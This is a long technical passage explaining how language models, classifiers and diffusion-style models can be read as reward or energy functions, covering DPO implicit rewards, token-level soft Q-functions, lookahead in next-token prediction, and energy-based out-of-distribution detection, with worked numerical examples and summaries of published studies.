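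The implicit reward measures how far a policy has moved from a reference model, so it depends on both models. After training, the policy runs without the reference, so exchanging the reference for another would change the implicit rewards but not the policy's answers.

Researchers may also choose the reference partly for convenience. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used comparisons between answers from an unknown model that they had no access to, so they made a reference by tuning an available model on the preferred answers. Researchers also choose the value of $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarization, and applying that value to the table would multiply every reward by five without changing the ranking.

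A low DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the policy gives preferred answers more often than rejected ones. Suppose the reference gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected answer 0.40, and training changes these to 0.02 and 0.20. The implicit rewards are again +0.069 and −0.069, so the loss is the same as in the first example, yet the policy produces the rejected answer ten times as often as the preferred one.

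Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue from such cases that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives when the reference strongly favours rejected answers. That conclusion seems too strong, because by their own equations the RLHF optimum can favour the rejected answer too. With the reference just described and $\beta = 0.1$, the RLHF optimum favours the rejected answer unless more than 59% of people prefer the better one. They acknowledge this, but regard it as the correct trade-off for RLHF and a failure for DPO. It more plausibly results from the KL penalty, which both methods share. They propose a constraint that makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones outright, which changes the objective.

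### What the reading assumes

The implicit reward equals the reward behind people's choices, up to a function of the prompt, only if the policy is the optimum of the KL-regularized objective. At $\beta = 0.1$, that optimum can be very far from the reference policy where training starts. If nine people in ten prefer one answer to another, the true rewards differ by $\log 9$, or about 2.2. To match that difference, training must multiply the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by $9^{10}$, which is about 3.5 billion. If training stops earlier, the implicit reward can rank the answers correctly but make the difference between them much too small.

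If all the recorded choices for a pair agree, or there is only one, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the reward gap grows and has no finite optimum. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Fisch and colleagues that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinite size, which often produces policies that give almost no probability even to preferred answers.

The preference data must also cover the answers that the reward is used to score. Comparing two answers constrains the difference between their rewards but does little to constrain the reward of an answer that no rater saw. The network still gives that answer some probability, so the formula assigns it a reward, but that reward depends on how the network happened to generalize. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats optimization outside the coverage of the preference data as a central risk for both explicit reward models and direct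 methods.

Finally, the choices have to fit the Bradley–Terry model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, note that this assumption is unreasonable for choices pooled across raters. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward, although none of the raters is indifferent.

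### Why preferred answers can become less likely

The DPO loss depends on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, not on their size. In the first example, the policy gave them 0.20 and 0.05. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.005 would produce the same loss, but both answers would then be less likely than under the reference, and 97.5% of the probability would be on answers outside the comparison.

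Something like this happens in practice. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO on test data and found large drops in the likelihood of both chosen and rejected answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answers' log-probability during successful training.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain part of it with an identity. Averaged over answers drawn from the reference model, the implicit reward is

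$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi).$$

This average is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference. Engineers often make the reference by tuning a model on the preferred answers. Those answers then resemble samples from the reference, so their average log-probability under the policy should fall during training. In a summarization experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected answers declined when the reference had been tuned this way. Without that tuning, the rewards of the chosen answers stayed above zero.

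That explanation can't be complete, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had not gone through this initial tuning. In their simplest experiments, they trained each model on a single prompt with one-token answers, which rules out interference between examples. The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten prompts. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

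They trace this to the way networks compute logits. A language model summarizes the text so far as a vector, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the summary in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Suppose the vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". The difference is (1, 0), and adding it to the summary changes the logits by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both.

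Longer answers can shift in the same way when the network represents the preferred and rejected texts similarly. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs with the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, which is good evidence that similarity was a cause.

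A negative implicit reward therefore does not show that the preference data disfavored an answer. Answers that no one compared can also have high implicit rewards if the policy gives them most of its probability.

### When DPO and reward-based training diverge

Swamy and colleagues prove that direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning on a learned reward model give the same policy if optimization is exact, the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, and the policy network can represent the optimum. The result holds even with little data, because both methods then make the same mistakes. A reward model cannot add information to the comparisons it learned from.

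Even so, two-stage methods usually do better in published comparisons. After experiments on summarization, Swamy and colleagues found most support for the explanation that a rule for recognizing a good summary may be simpler than a policy for writing one, and therefore easier to learn from limited preference data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules. They present this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, not as established.

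*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the networks can represent everything they need to, but still assumes unlimited data and exact optimization. This gives four cases.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the optimal policy | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF may fall short |
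| Policy network cannot represent it | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may fall short | Equal if both networks express the same rewards; otherwise either may do better |

The lower-left case matters most for reading a policy as a reward model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO picks the implicit reward that best fits the comparisons, out of those the network can express. If the true reward isn't among them, the reward DPO picks depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

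Their example has three answers with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a reference policy that gives each probability 1/3. The trained policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between the first answer and the third. People usually prefer the first, and DPO can fit that only by raising $\theta$, which makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely. The next table shows the results for $\beta = 10$.

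| Answer | True reward | Reference | After DPO | After reward-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| Second | 2 | 33.3% | 30.1% | 35.1% |
| Third | 0 | 33.3% | 33.2% | 33.3% |
| Average reward | | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

DPO leaves the policy worse than it started, and the implicit reward ranks the best answer last. DPO would move $\theta$ in the right direction if most comparisons were between the first and second answers. Noise and optimization error don't cause the failure, because the example assumes unlimited data that fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Poor coverage doesn't cause it either, because the reference policy gives each answer probability 1/3.

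A real network has billions of parameters, so the example proves only that the failure is possible. Gopalan and colleagues offer some practical evidence with AuxDPO, a modified version of DPO that adds auxiliary variables to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on a broad set of knowledge questions. It answered 25.4% correctly before this training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

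The methods also differ in how much data they need. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the true reward. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can achieve an error of about $k \log d / n$. For 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the numerators are 10,000 and about 92. DPO does worse because a simple reward function can become complicated when it is rewritten as a log-ratio of policies.

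### Applying the formula to a policy trained another way

DPO fits differences in implicit reward to people's choices, and its loss measures the fit on the training comparisons. One can also compute the same log-ratio for a policy whose training never used it. The policy is still optimal for this reward by construction, relative to the chosen reference, but the reward may have nothing to do with human preferences.

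For a policy tuned by RLHF, the formula returns the explicit reward model's score minus $\beta \log Z(x)$ if training reached the optimum and the calculation uses the original reference and $\beta$. Training can fall short of the optimum, as PPO did in the film-review test, where it was trained on the true reward but still did worse than DPO on their shared objective. The PPO policy's log-ratios would therefore give a somewhat different reward from the classifier's.

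For a policy tuned by imitation, the log-ratio measures how much the tuning raised each text's probability. A model tuned on legal letters would have high implicit rewards for legal phrases, whether or not anyone thought they made good answers. Benchmark tests are needed to determine whether such scores agree with human judgements on new comparisons.

Engineers can use these log-ratios without settling what they mean. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) discusses methods that, for each token, divide a tuned model's probability by its reference model's and multiply a different model's probability by the result. Suppose the different model considers two next tokens equally likely, and tuning has doubled the probability of one and halved that of the other. Once the products are normalized, the probabilities are 80% and 20%. The log-ratio then affects a model that had no part in the original tuning,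 but only because an engineer has put it into the calculation.

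## Next-token predictors as soft Q-functions

Direct preference optimization treats a whole answer as one action. But a language model produces the answer token by token, so one can apply the inversion formula to each token instead. This gives any language model a token-level reward, but the model's probabilities don't determine how much of an answer's reward belongs to each token.

### Text generation as a decision process

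Rafailov and colleagues set out the token-level version in *From r to Q*. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The environment only appends that token to the text. The process stops when the model produces an end marker, and no reward follows.

This is simpler than the robot's office. The chosen token fully determines the next state, so the formula needs no expectation over next states. Every text ends, so future rewards can count in full, with $\gamma = 1$. Write $s \oplus a$ for the text $s$ followed by the token $a$. The inversion formula becomes

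$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s \oplus a),$$

with $V = 0$ for a finished text.

The robot's equations needed a discount factor below one to guarantee a single solution. The equations for text generation don't, because each token makes the text longer, so the process never returns to an earlier state. Given a reward, one can compute $V$ by starting from the finished texts, where it is known, and working backwards to the prompt.

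All this holds while the model writes on its own. In a dialogue, the state also includes another person's replies, which the model's tokens don't determine. *Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) covers this more general setting, where the expectation over next states is needed again.

### A two-step example

Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. B completes the text. A is followed by C or D, each with probability 0.5, and either one completes the text. With $\alpha = 1$ and $V = 0$ at the prompt, the only free number is the value after A. The table shows the rewards for three choices of that value.

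| | Probability | Reward if V = 0 after A | Reward if V = 2 after A | Reward if V = −0.223 after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.8 | −0.223 | −2.223 | 0 |
| Token B | 0.2 | −1.609 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
| Token C or D, after A | 0.5 each | −0.693 | 1.307 | −0.916 |
| Complete text AC or AD | 0.4 each | −0.916 | −0.916 | −0.916 |
| Complete text B | 0.2 | −1.609 | −1.609 | −1.609 |

With $V = 0$ everywhere, each token's reward is its log-probability, and A scores higher than B. Setting $V = 2$ after A lowers A's reward to −2.223, below B's, and raises the rewards of C and D by 2. The total reward of each complete text is unchanged. The last column puts the entire reward on the final token, as an engineer would when scoring only finished answers.

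The policy is soft-optimal for all three rewards. A is the more rewarding opening under the first set and B is under the second, so the policy's probabilities don't determine which opening is more rewarding. They do determine the difference in reward between complete texts, and AC's total is 0.693 higher than B's in every column. Changing $V$ at the prompt would add the same constant to the total for every complete text, so this difference would stay the same.

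These rewards differ by potential shaping, the change in some function of state from one state to the next. Raising $V$ after A from 0 to 2 is a logit shift that adds 2 to the logits of both C and D.

### Some reward for every language model

Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards and optimal soft Q-functions match one to one in the token-level process. Subtracting the next state's soft value from the Q-value gives the reward, $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s \oplus a)$. (With a KL penalty, one also subtracts $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)$.) To show that two different rewards can't share a Q-function, they work backwards from the finished texts to the first token they reach where the rewards differ. All later rewards agree, so the soft values after that token agree too, and the Q-values at that token differ by exactly as much as the rewards do.

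Any set of logits is therefore a valid soft Q-function, and every language model is soft-optimal for some reward, even one with random weights.

The match is between rewards and Q-functions, though, and adding the same constant to every logit changes the Q-function without changing the policy. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this free parameter. They add that the reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved" and that the values may not change smoothly from one token to the next.

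One way to choose $V$ is to take the log-sum-exp of the network's raw logits, which gives a definite value for every text. But the ordinary training loss depends only on probabilities, so it doesn't determine this value. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which uses raw logits to detect unreliable answers, attributes their energy-like behaviour to the network's initialization and to regularization (training methods that discourage extreme weights). It describes the loss as insensitive to the logits' scale. Strictly, the loss is insensitive to adding the same constant to every logit, since multiplying the logits would change the probabilities.

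Raw logits may still carry useful information. In *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, Minut et al. (2026) use only the output logits to compute discrepancies between energy values during generation, and find that these discrepancies correlate with factual errors. Slides for the paper also mention false alarms on punctuation and on words that begin a sentence. Such a correlation could make raw logits useful for flagging errors, but it wouldn't show that the reward computed from them is the right one.

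Hong and colleagues state that one can't naturally derive a Q-function from a pretrained language model. This is compatible with Rafailov and colleagues' result, because Hong and colleagues want the Q-function for a task that an engineer has specified, such as winning a language game. The theorem gives a Q-function for some reward, which need not be the reward for that task.

Their method, Q-SFT, needs extra training to get from one to the other. It weights each token in the training data by an estimate of the return that follows, until the token's probability itself approximates its Q-value. If total reward never exceeds one, and leaving aside sampling error and tokens with negligible value, the learned probability satisfies

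$$Q^*(s,a) \;\ge\; p(a \mid s) \;\ge\; Q^*(s,a)\,\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the token's frequency in the data. A token with a true value of 0.6 that appears half the time would end up with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. None of this would be necessary if a pretrained model's logits already measured success at the engineer's task.

### Credit for single tokens

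For a tuned model, the log-ratio to the reference model gives each token an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that at the optimum

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s \oplus a) - V(s).$$

The last two terms measure how much the token changed the value expected from the rest of the text. They cancel when summed over a complete answer, except for the value of the prompt, so the token-level derivation gives the same DPO loss.

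The two-step example shows how this affects credit assignment. Suppose the reference model gives A and B 50% each, and after A gives C and D 50% each. An engineer awards 1.386 points to the finished texts AC and AD and nothing to B, with $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy is the one in the table, and its log-ratios are +0.470 for A, −0.916 for B, and zero for C and D. The engineer gave the points for AC and AD at the last token, but only the first token has a nonzero log-ratio, because it determines whether the text earns the points.

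Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a real model assigns credit this way by using DPO to tune Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had asked for $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000. The researchers changed a correct summary to mention a 250k offer and a management position, then coloured each token by its log-ratio. Both false details stood out, even though the second came after the first, and the other tokens kept similar values. Two further examples, with "busted knee" and "iPhone" as the false details, gave the same result.

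This is qualitative evidence from a few examples, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study. If the result holds up, it would show that the log-ratio is a useful error detector, but not that the model has a token-level objective, because people compared whole summaries and their choices constrained only the total rewards. In the two-step example, an observer could add 2 to the rewards of both C and D, subtract 2 from A's, and fit the same comparisons equally well.

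The second experiment used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and extends them all. Summing the formula above along a partial text shows that $\beta$ times its log-probability equals, up to a constant, its accumulated reward (including the reference model's contribution) plus the soft value of the point it has reached. Searching for probable text under an optimal tuned policy is therefore the same as searching for text with high regularized reward.

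GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with the ones people had preferred, on 256 test prompts. Keeping five partial texts (beams) instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. One summary written with 20 beams went on to repeat the post it was supposed to summarize. A 6-billion-parameter model tuned with PPO followed a similar pattern, except that two beams helped and more than two hurt.

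Rafailov and colleagues interpret the decline as over-optimization, in which a stronger search finds text that scores well on an imperfect learned reward but is actually worse. That is plausible, but the growth in length is odd. Each extra token can only lower a text's log-probability or leave it unchanged, so a search for probability alone should tend to produce short answers. Many beam-search programs divide the score by length, which might explain the long summaries, but then the search would no longer maximize the total in the formula. The gain from five beams is also ambiguous, because beam search can help for reasons unrelated to preferences. Running the same search on the reference model would show how much of the gain comes from tuning.

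### From token scores to whole-text scores

Blondel and colleagues derive the same equations from the chain rule of probability, under which a text's probability is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. They compare next-token predictors with energy-based models, which give each complete answer a single score $R(x,y)$, the negative of its energy, and make the answer's probability proportional to the exponential of that score.

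Suppose $R$ is a sum of token rewards $r$. This is no restriction, because one can always put the whole score on the last token. A next-token predictor with logits $q$ then defines the same distribution over answers if

$$q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V(s \oplus y), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{y'} \exp q(s,y'),$$

with $q = r$ for the end marker. Each $r$ gives exactly one $q$, and each $q$ exactly one $r$. In the last column of the table, A has no reward of its own, and the value after it is $\log(e^{-0.916} + e^{-0.916}) = -0.223$. That makes A's logit −0.223 and B's −1.609, and the softmax returns 80% and 20%.

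Converting $q$ to $r$ takes little compute, because the network already outputs the logits at each position of an answer and the conversion needs only their log-sum-exp and a subtraction. For a vocabulary of $N$ tokens and an answer of $T$ tokens, the number of operations is proportional to $NT$, which is 5 million for a vocabulary of 50,000 and an answer of 100 tokens. Computing $q$ from $r$ requires a sum over every possible continuation, which takes on the order of $N^T$ operations, or about $10^{470}$ for the same numbers. Anyone with access to a model's logits can therefore extract a reward from it, but computing the optimal policy for a given reward with this sum is infeasible, so reinforcement learning approximates it instead.

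Next-token training on example texts avoids the computationally demanding conversion from $r$ to $q$. Blondel and colleagues prove that if one fits both kinds of model by maximizing the probability of the data, the lowest achievable loss is the same, and the best $q$ is the exact conversion of the best $r$. The proof treats $q$ and $r$ as tables with a free entry for every possible text and next token, so it does not address whether a network can represent the best table or whether training will find it.

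For networks that only approximate the right logits, they prove the bound

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_q \,\|\, p_R) \le 2T \max_{s,y} |q^*(s,y) - q(s,y)|,$$

where $p_q$ and $p_R$ are the two models' distributions over answers and $q^*$ is the exact conversion of $r$. The maximum covers every possible text and next token, including very unlikely ones. If the worst error is 0.01 and answers can have 100 tokens, the bound is 2, which permits an average discrepancy in log-probability of 2, or a factor of about 7. They also show that some transformer can make the error as small as one likes, although its internal vectors must grow with the vocabulary.

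A small logit error guarantees similar behaviour, but the converse is false. For example, if $q$ equals $q^*$ except that every logit in one state is 10 higher, the bound for a 100-token answer is 2,000, but the actual divergence is zero.

Blondel and colleagues tested their results in settings small enough to enumerate every text. One had a vocabulary of 8 tokens and texts of length 4 (4,096 texts), and another had 4 tokens and length 8 (65,536 texts). The transformers had 3,633 or 76,609 parameters. The next-token and energy-based versions reached the same minimum loss and had very similar loss curves throughout training. The converted scores of the energy-based model also matched the next-token model's logits, after the researchers subtracted the average from each set of logits to remove the free constant.

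The match failed when the target distribution put almost all its probability on a single text. The two models' distributions still converged, but their logits stayed apart because many different scores produce a probability close to one. Rewards extracted from such models could therefore differ widely even though the models write the same text. The tests confirm the algebra under nearly ideal conditions, but they are weak evidence about whether training brings a large network close to the minimum.

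### What "lookahead" means

Blondel and colleagues conclude that next-token predictors can look ahead, in the sense that the term $V(s \oplus y)$ combines the values of every continuation. The correct probability of opening with A is the total probability of all texts that begin with A, so it depends on what can come later.

Suppose A led to ten continuations with probability 0.1 each, instead of two with 0.5. Each complete text beginning with A would have a probability of 0.08, so B, at 0.2, would be the most probable single text, and beam search with two beams would return it. The model would still start with A 80% of the time, because the soft value counts all ten continuations together.

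Lookahead in this sense depends only on the numbers a model outputs, not on how it computes them. A lookup table of correct next-token probabilities would also have it, just as the robot follows its two-row table and recharges without considering the cans it will collect later. In a lay summary for the ICML conference, Blondel and colleagues write that a perfect next-word predictor acts "as if it had planned out its entire response". This describes the predictor's behaviour and leaves open whether the network compares possible continuations internally.

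They also acknowledge that the equation is hard for a network to satisfy. The network must compute each token's logit from the preceding text alone, but that logit must include both the token's immediate score and the soft value of everything that could follow. An energy-based model, by contrast, receives the whole answer before scoring it.

### Whether next-token training teaches planning

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that training can fail to produce these forward-looking logits, though they accept that a next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts. They set aside the common objection that errors accumulate. A 1% error rate per token does give an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens, but a program that checks the output and backtracks could repair such errors if the model had learned accurate predictions.

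The test is a path-finding task on a graph where several separate paths lead outwards from a start node and one of them ends at the goal. The prompt lists the graph's connections and names the start and the goal, and the model has to write out the path between them. Only the first step is difficult, because every later node has a single way onward. The model could find that step by tracing the path back from the goal.

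In standard training, called teacher forcing, the network predicts each token of the answer while seeing the true tokens before it. For every node after the first step, the network can look up the previous node in the list and copy its neighbour, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. Once the network has learned the cheat, the later tokens no longer help it learn the backward trace, so it has to learn the first step from the first token alone, which is much harder.

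Transformers and Mamba, a different network design, both failed on new graphs from the same distribution as the training graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan then tried training without the true answer tokens in the input, so that the network had to predict several future tokens at once. This solved the task in some settings, but Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, notes that it did not work consistently. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) lists accuracies of 50%, 49% and 100% for different training methods on the task, which suggests that the training method matters more than the task's difficulty.

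Blondel and colleagues reply that the minimum of the next-token loss does include lookahead, so the problem is the difficulty of reaching that minimum, not the objective. They cite Frydenlund's work, which attributes these failures to overfitting to spurious correlations. Blondel and colleagues' theorem rules out the strongest criticism, that next-token prediction can't plan even in principle. It can't rebut the experiments, because it excludes the optimization and approximation errors that Bachmann and Nagarajan describe. Training on an objective with a correct minimum can still go badly if the objective makes an easy shortcut available.

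The failed models also show that being soft-optimal for some reward doesn't make a language model good at its task. On a graph with one path to the goal and one to a dead end, a model might guess the first step at random and then follow the connections correctly. With $\alpha = 1$ and $V = 0$, this model is soft-optimal for a reward that gives both paths the same total, $\log 0.5$, or about −0.693.

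## Classifiers and diffusion models read as energy functions

One can treat an image classifier as a policy that acts only once, with the image as the state and the label as the action. A logit is then the soft Q-value of a label, and the log-sum-exp of the logits is the soft value of the image. Training on probabilities leaves this soft value undetermined, as it does for language models. Some researchers have used it anyway to measure how likely the image itself is.

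### A density over images

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, start from a classifier that gives label $y$ the logit $f(x)[y]$ on image $x$. They define the energy of an image and a label together as minus the logit:

$$E(x,y) = -f(x)[y], \qquad p(x,y) = \frac{\exp(f(x)[y])}{Z}.$$

The constant $Z$ adds up the numerator over every possible image and label, which nobody can compute in practice. Summing over labels gives an energy for the image alone, and with it a density, which measures how common images like this one are:

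$$E(x) = -\log \sum_y \exp(f(x)[y]), \qquad p(x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z}.$$

Dividing $p(x,y)$ by $p(x)$ cancels $Z$ and gives the usual softmax over labels. The classifier's predictions are therefore unchanged, but its logits now also define a density over images.

| | Cat logit | Dog logit | Car logit | Class probabilities | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 5 | 2 | 1 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | −5.07 |
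| Image B | 3 | 0 | −1 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | −3.07 |
| Image B, after adding 4 to its logits | 7 | 4 | 3 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | −7.07 |

In the first two rows, image A's energy is 2 lower than image B's, so its implied density is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as high. In the last row, a logit shift reverses the order, and image B's implied density is 7.4 times image A's.

Adding any function $g(x)$ to all the logits multiplies the unnormalized density by $\exp(g(x))$ but doesn't change the class probabilities or cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. More labelled images would therefore not determine which $g$ is right. For any density $q(x)$, choosing $g(x) = \log q(x) + E(x)$ makes the classifier imply exactly that density, even one that assigns higher probability to television static than to photographs.

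### Gradients that depend on the free function

The same freedom affects a popular way of explaining classifiers, which is to compute how strongly each pixel influences the logit of the chosen label and display the result as a heatmap. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding $g(x)$ to every logit adds the gradient of $g$ to every such map but leaves the loss and its gradient unchanged. One can therefore give a classifier almost any heatmap without changing its predictions.

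Their argument is algebraic, and *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a standard image network. In one example, the heatmap should locate a soccer ball. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, but heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

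Heatmaps from ordinary networks still look sensible, and Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because ordinary training happens to bring the implied density close to the real distribution of images. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) with an extra penalty that improves the implied density, or with one that makes it worse. The penalty that improves the density is a form of score matching, which fits the gradient of the log-density to the data. They then generated images by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise one label's logit, and had a separately trained classifier label the results.

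| Training | Accuracy on real images | Generated images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| With score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| With the opposite penalty | 74.9% | 16.4% |

Better density training also produced heatmaps that were better at identifying unimportant pixels, even when used to explain the ordinary network. This supports the link between density and heatmaps. The evidence that ordinary training produces a good density is weaker. A logit is the sum of the label's log-probability and the image's soft value, so changing an image to raise its "cat" logit can produce a recognizable cat by raising the log-probability alone. In a more direct test, Srinivas and Fleuret added random noise to real images and found that the ordinary network assigned the noisy versions a higher density than the originals. They leave open why ordinary training would align the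 two densities.

### Training the density as well

Grathwohl and colleagues do not rely on ordinary training to produce a good density. Their method, the joint energy-based model (JEM), maximizes

$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x).$$

The first term is ordinary classifier training. For the second, the algorithm lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates. Each generated image starts as noise or an earlier sample and takes 20 small steps towards lower energy, with some randomness added at each step. If the model assigns low energy to images that don't resemble the data, these steps tend to reach them, and the next update raises their energy.

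With the second term, adding $g(x)$ changes the loss unless $g$ is the same for every image. This leaves one free constant for the entire model instead of one per image.

In 2019, JEM rivalled the best available models at both classifying and generating images. On the ten-category CIFAR-10 dataset, it classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a standard network and at most 70.3% for the earlier hybrid models in the comparison. Its generated images came close to those of dedicated generators on one quality measure but fell well short on another. On CIFAR-100, it was two percentage points less accurate than a baseline of the same design, but its confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, while the baseline was badly overconfident. Training runs regularly diverged, and the researchers had to restart them with different settings.

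*Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to models that generate text token by token. It treats minus the logit as an energy and adds a training term that contrasts real texts with the model's own. This objective gives a definite meaning to the sum of the exponentiated logits after a partial text. Relative to its average, the sum measures how much more probable that text is under the energy-based reading than under the ordinary token-by-token reading. The paper reports better results than relevant baselines in language modelling and translation.

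These studies show that the spare number can hold a density if someone trains it to. An ordinary classifier has had no such training.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

The raw energy of an ordinary classifier can still help detect images unlike anything in its training data. Classifiers often label such images confidently. A simple detection method rejects an image if its highest class probability is low. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, instead reject an image if its energy $E(x)$ is high, without retraining the network.

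They tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with six other image collections as unfamiliar inputs. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, the probability method also passed 51.0% of unfamiliar images, while the energy method passed 33.0%. The network gave one unfamiliar photograph of a house number a top probability of 0.99, almost the same as the 1.0 it gave a familiar image, but the house-number photograph had an energy of −7.11 and the familiar image had an energy of −11.19.

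The advantage varied across tests. For photographs of textures, the energy method let fewer unfamiliar images through at the 95% threshold but separated the two groups less well when all thresholds were taken together. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the share of unfamiliar images that passed fell only from 80.4% to 73.6%, while an older method based on the network's internal features reached 54.0%. Later researchers have kept using the score and looking for ways around its weaknesses. *FEVER-OOD* (2024) is about vulnerabilities in free-energy detection, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detection methods on images of plant disease, notes that the energy gap may not be optimal in a network that never saw unfamiliar images during training.

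Liu and colleagues addressed this by retraining the network with penalties for familiar images above one energy level and for unfamiliar images below another. They used a large collection of web images as the unfamiliar examples. The share that passed on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.3%. Because these penalties apply to the energy itself, they fix $g(x)$ directly on the training images.

It is harder to explain why the score works without such training. Liu and colleagues argue that energy is theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives a common justification, that $\log Z$ is the same for every image, so energy can stand in for the negative log-density. This is correct if we accept the classifier's logits as a model of the density. But it gives no reason to prefer these logits to the same logits plus $g(x)$, which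 differs from image to image.

The detection results also suggest that the score measures something other than density. Liu and colleagues compared their method with JEM, whose training targets the density. Each number below is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen familiar image as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Score, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces |
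|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, highest class probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The explicitly trained density is the worst detector of the three. Grathwohl and colleagues report a more extreme result for Glow, a model built to estimate densities. It scored 0.05 on house numbers, meaning it gave the house number a higher density than the familiar photograph about 95% of the time. Because even models trained to estimate density can fail at this task, success at it is poor evidence that a classifier's energy is a density.

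### What could fix the level of the logits

A more modest explanation comes from the way classifiers learn. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a label's logit is the label's predicted probability, with one subtracted if the label is correct. These derivatives sum to zero across the labels, so training never directly pushes the average logit up or down.

In the last layer of a typical network, each logit is the inner product of the image's feature vector with a weight vector for the label, plus a constant. Plain gradient descent leaves the sum of the weight vectors unchanged, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, drives that sum towards zero. The average logit therefore ends up close to zero for every image, so the training procedure determines $g(x)$ even though the loss does not depend on it.

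If the average logit is exactly zero and there are $K$ labels, the energy becomes

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_y \log p(y \mid x),$$

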